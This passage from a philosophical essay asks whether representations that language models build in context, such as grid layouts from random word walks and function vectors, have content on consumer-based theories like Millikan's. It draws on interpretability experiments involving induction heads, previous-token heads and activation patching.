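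### Testing whether the model can use the layout

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a state deployable in a context if it helps cause the response there, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it. Using lines of words as well as grids, they first confirmed that the hidden layout appears in the activations of four open models (three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2).

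One experiment varied only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued with a valid neighbour when the walk began their own reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. In the second case, only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer, and the layout was at least as clear in the activations as in the first. A longer walk didn't help.

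In the other experiment, the prompt contained the walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Its accuracy reached only about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid, for both one-step and two-step rules.

Even 40% may overstate how much the models used the layout. For the one-step rule, a model could be right 33% of the time by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one in the walk. For the two-step rule, picking at random from the words exactly two moves away on the grid would be right 25% of the time, and a model could find most of those words by noting what came two places after the given word in the walk.

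When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored over 75%, so the rules themselves weren't the main obstacle. They also found that the same words had less grid-like activations in the examples than in the walk. Part of the problem may therefore be that the layout was missing from the states the models were working with, rather than that the models ignored it.

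The team also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, all models from 2025 that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They did better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates. If a reasoning model writes down where each word belongs, it can read that text directly when generating later tokens. The text would then represent the layout, whether or not the activations during the walk did.

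### A map or a by-product

The grid in Llama's activations may have a much simpler explanation. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) attributes it to a mechanism that copies earlier text. At each position, "previous-token" heads record which token came just before, and "induction" heads then use these records. If "apple bird" occurred earlier and "apple" occurs again, the induction heads find the earlier "bird" through its record of "apple" and make "bird" more likely to come next. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying gives a valid next word without a map.

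With all its attention heads intact, Llama put about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours by the end of a long walk. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 40%, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%. Removing 32 random heads only reduced it to about 85%.

The layout responded differently. It survived the loss of the induction heads but not of the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes roughly

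new vector = own vector + average of its neighbours' vectors

Neighbours therefore become more alike. When Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, a plot of the results showed a clear grid. This doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, argues that the layout does contribute to the model's predictions. When he removed a three-dimensional part of Llama's activations that contained most of the grid, the probability the model gave to valid neighbours fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. Removing the grid dimensions also added to the damage from removing previous-token heads.

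This is a weak comparison, however, because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain very little of the variation in the activations. The part Ransome removed also helps to tell the 16 words apart, so removing it could harm the model's predictions even if the distances between words played no role. A better experiment would swap the positions of "apple" and "sand" in the layout while keeping their identities and the records of previous words intact. If the model then treated the neighbours of "sand" as the neighbours of "apple", that would be good evidence that it uses the layout.

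### What the grid states inherit

Roloff's conditions give different results for the state at a single word and for the layout of all 16. In "apple bird", a previous-token head produces the state at "bird". Training presumably favoured this head because ordinary text repeats itself. Once an article has mentioned Juana Ortiz, for example, "Ortiz" is likely to follow the next "Juana". The head's first function, F1, would be to record whatever token came just before. F2 would be to help later heads find where that token appeared earlier and copy what followed it. Both functions are relational, and the adaptor in this example is the word "apple".

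The state also meets the second condition, since the head helps with copying by first making the record. It meets the third condition even though a random walk of unrelated words is not ordinary text, because the head does the same thing with the walk as with an article about Juana Ortiz.

Roloff considers a more extreme case of unusual surroundings. Nicotine releases dopamine, which strengthens connections in the brain even though nothing rewarding has happened. Garson and Papineau argue that the strengthened connections have no derived functions, because the learning system isn't working Normally. Roloff replies that the process is close enough to the Normal one, because dopamine strengthens connections in the usual way and only the cause of its release is abnormal. If that reply succeeds, the random walk poses no problem.

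The state at "bird" therefore has a derived function and a new but very narrow content, that "apple" came just before. If the state recorded "milk" instead, it would be wrong, and later heads would predict "bird" after "milk" even if the two words weren't next to each other.

If Arditi is right, the layout fails the first condition. Previous-token heads have the function of recording the previous word, and no component has the function of arranging words by their distance on a hidden grid. The arrangement would then be a side effect of recording, as noise is a side effect of the heart's pumping, and it would inherit no function from its producer.

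What would count as an error in the layout is also unclear. Park and colleagues' plot of the grid was wide in the middle and cramped at the edges, because the walk visits the middle more often. The edges are wrong if the layout represents distances on the grid, but may be accurate if it represents how often words have followed one another. A consumer that relied on only one of these would show which the layout represents, but the experiments haven't identified one.

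One could still argue that the grid has a broader content. Millikan notes in *Biofunctions* that most biological traits have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next. Training texts include directions, family trees and descriptions of rooms, and a model that could arrange things by the relations described in a text would predict many of these texts better. If training produced a mechanism with that general function, the grid could inherit the function of guiding any later task that depends on the layout. Its failure to guide Lepori's two-step rule would then be a failure to perform its function.

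Lepori's results fit the narrow function better. An induction head copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When the walk is in the user's message, the current token at the start of the reply is a marker that opens the model's turn, and copying what followed earlier markers does not help the model find a neighbour of the last word. The two-step rule also does not follow from recording the previous word and copying what came next. On this reading, the states performed their function, but the tasks required something else.

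A state can also have content on an occasion when nothing uses it. If a bee dances and no other bee is watching, the dance still has the function of sending bees to the nectar, because it comes from a mechanism with that function. In the same way, the record of "apple" keeps its narrow content even if "apple" never occurs again and no head attends to the record. So a state that Lepori and colleagues find inert in one context may still have content. This argument doesn't extend to a truth direction that no consumer relied on during training, because it has no function to inherit.

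On Shea's theory, the records may still have content, because their correlation with earlier words helps to explain the model's success at continuing the walk. For this to hold, continuing the walk would have to be a task function. It could count as part of a broader task function that training stabilised, such as continuing repeated text, without any new stabilisation within the prompt. If copying accounts for the model's predictions, the match between the layout and the grid would add nothing to the explanation.

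### Vectors that carry a task

A prompt can also produce states that the rest of the model clearly uses. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a good model continues with "dirty". In a 2024 paper, Eric Todd and colleagues showed that a few attention heads carry much of what the examples convey. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers average these heads' outputs at the last token over many prompts for the same task to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations for a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

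To find these heads, researchers take each head's average output on prompts with sensible examples and patch it into a prompt whose examples make no sense, such as "house → cold". They then pick the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer. Function vectors are better candidates for content than the grid because researchers choose them by their effect on later processing.

It is less clear what function vectors represent. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them from four models for seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals. They used open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. A vector that represented only "opposite" should be much the same in every format. But for the same relation, the vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those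 from multiple-choice prompts. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that the vectors group by relation in open-ended prompts but not in multiple-choice ones.

One prompt in the 2026 study mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and ended in "salty →". Llama 3.1 70B would normally have translated the word. Adding the vector for opposites taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector taken from French examples instead raised the probability of the first pieces of French words for "sweet", and the vector taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

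A consumer-based theory doesn't count the bracket as a mistake, because later layers have to produce the next token, and in those multiple-choice prompts the answer began with a bracket. A vector that left out the format would have been less useful to those layers. The function vector's content is therefore closer to a directive, such as "give the opposite, in this format", than to a description of a relation. The heads that write the vector would have the relational function of passing on whatever the examples call for, and each new vector would inherit the function of making later layers produce it.

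Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. They added these outputs to get what they call concept vectors. The concept vector for opposites made "sweet" more likely by 35 to 54 points in the "salty" prompt, whichever format the vector came from. When the formats matched, though, concept vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors. The two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads, and in each model the two top-20 lists shared at most four.

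The concept vector looks more like a representation of oppositeness, because it stays similar across formats. But the researchers selected its heads for that similarity, and patching gave little sign that the model relies on them to do the task, even when the researchers moved activations from one format to another. Steering shows that later layers can respond to a concept vector, but on a consumer-based theory, the vector has content only if those layers also rely on it when nobody adds it from outside.

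*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that a model uses an abstract structure it built from a prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B definitions paired with words, such as "small, buzzing insect ⇒ bee", and then a new definition. From the middle layers onward, a small part of the activations kept the same internal arrangement of concepts across different sets of examples.

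Garbling the definitions in the examples made the right answer much less likely. Restoring only this part of the activations at about layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability. Removing that part from a normal run made the right answer less likely, though the model could partly compensate.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether relations between the states matter. They took the difference between the states for two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit another set, and added it there. The model's preference shifted from the original concept towards the other one. Later layers evidently respond to the relations between these states. No one has shown this for the distances in Park's grid.

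However, the concepts in this experiment, such as bees and clocks, had appeared throughout Llama's training data, and the prompt only showed which task to perform. Llama's states for these concepts could therefore have functions they acquired during training. The grid is a harder test for Millikan's answer because "apple" and "bird" are neighbours only in that prompt.
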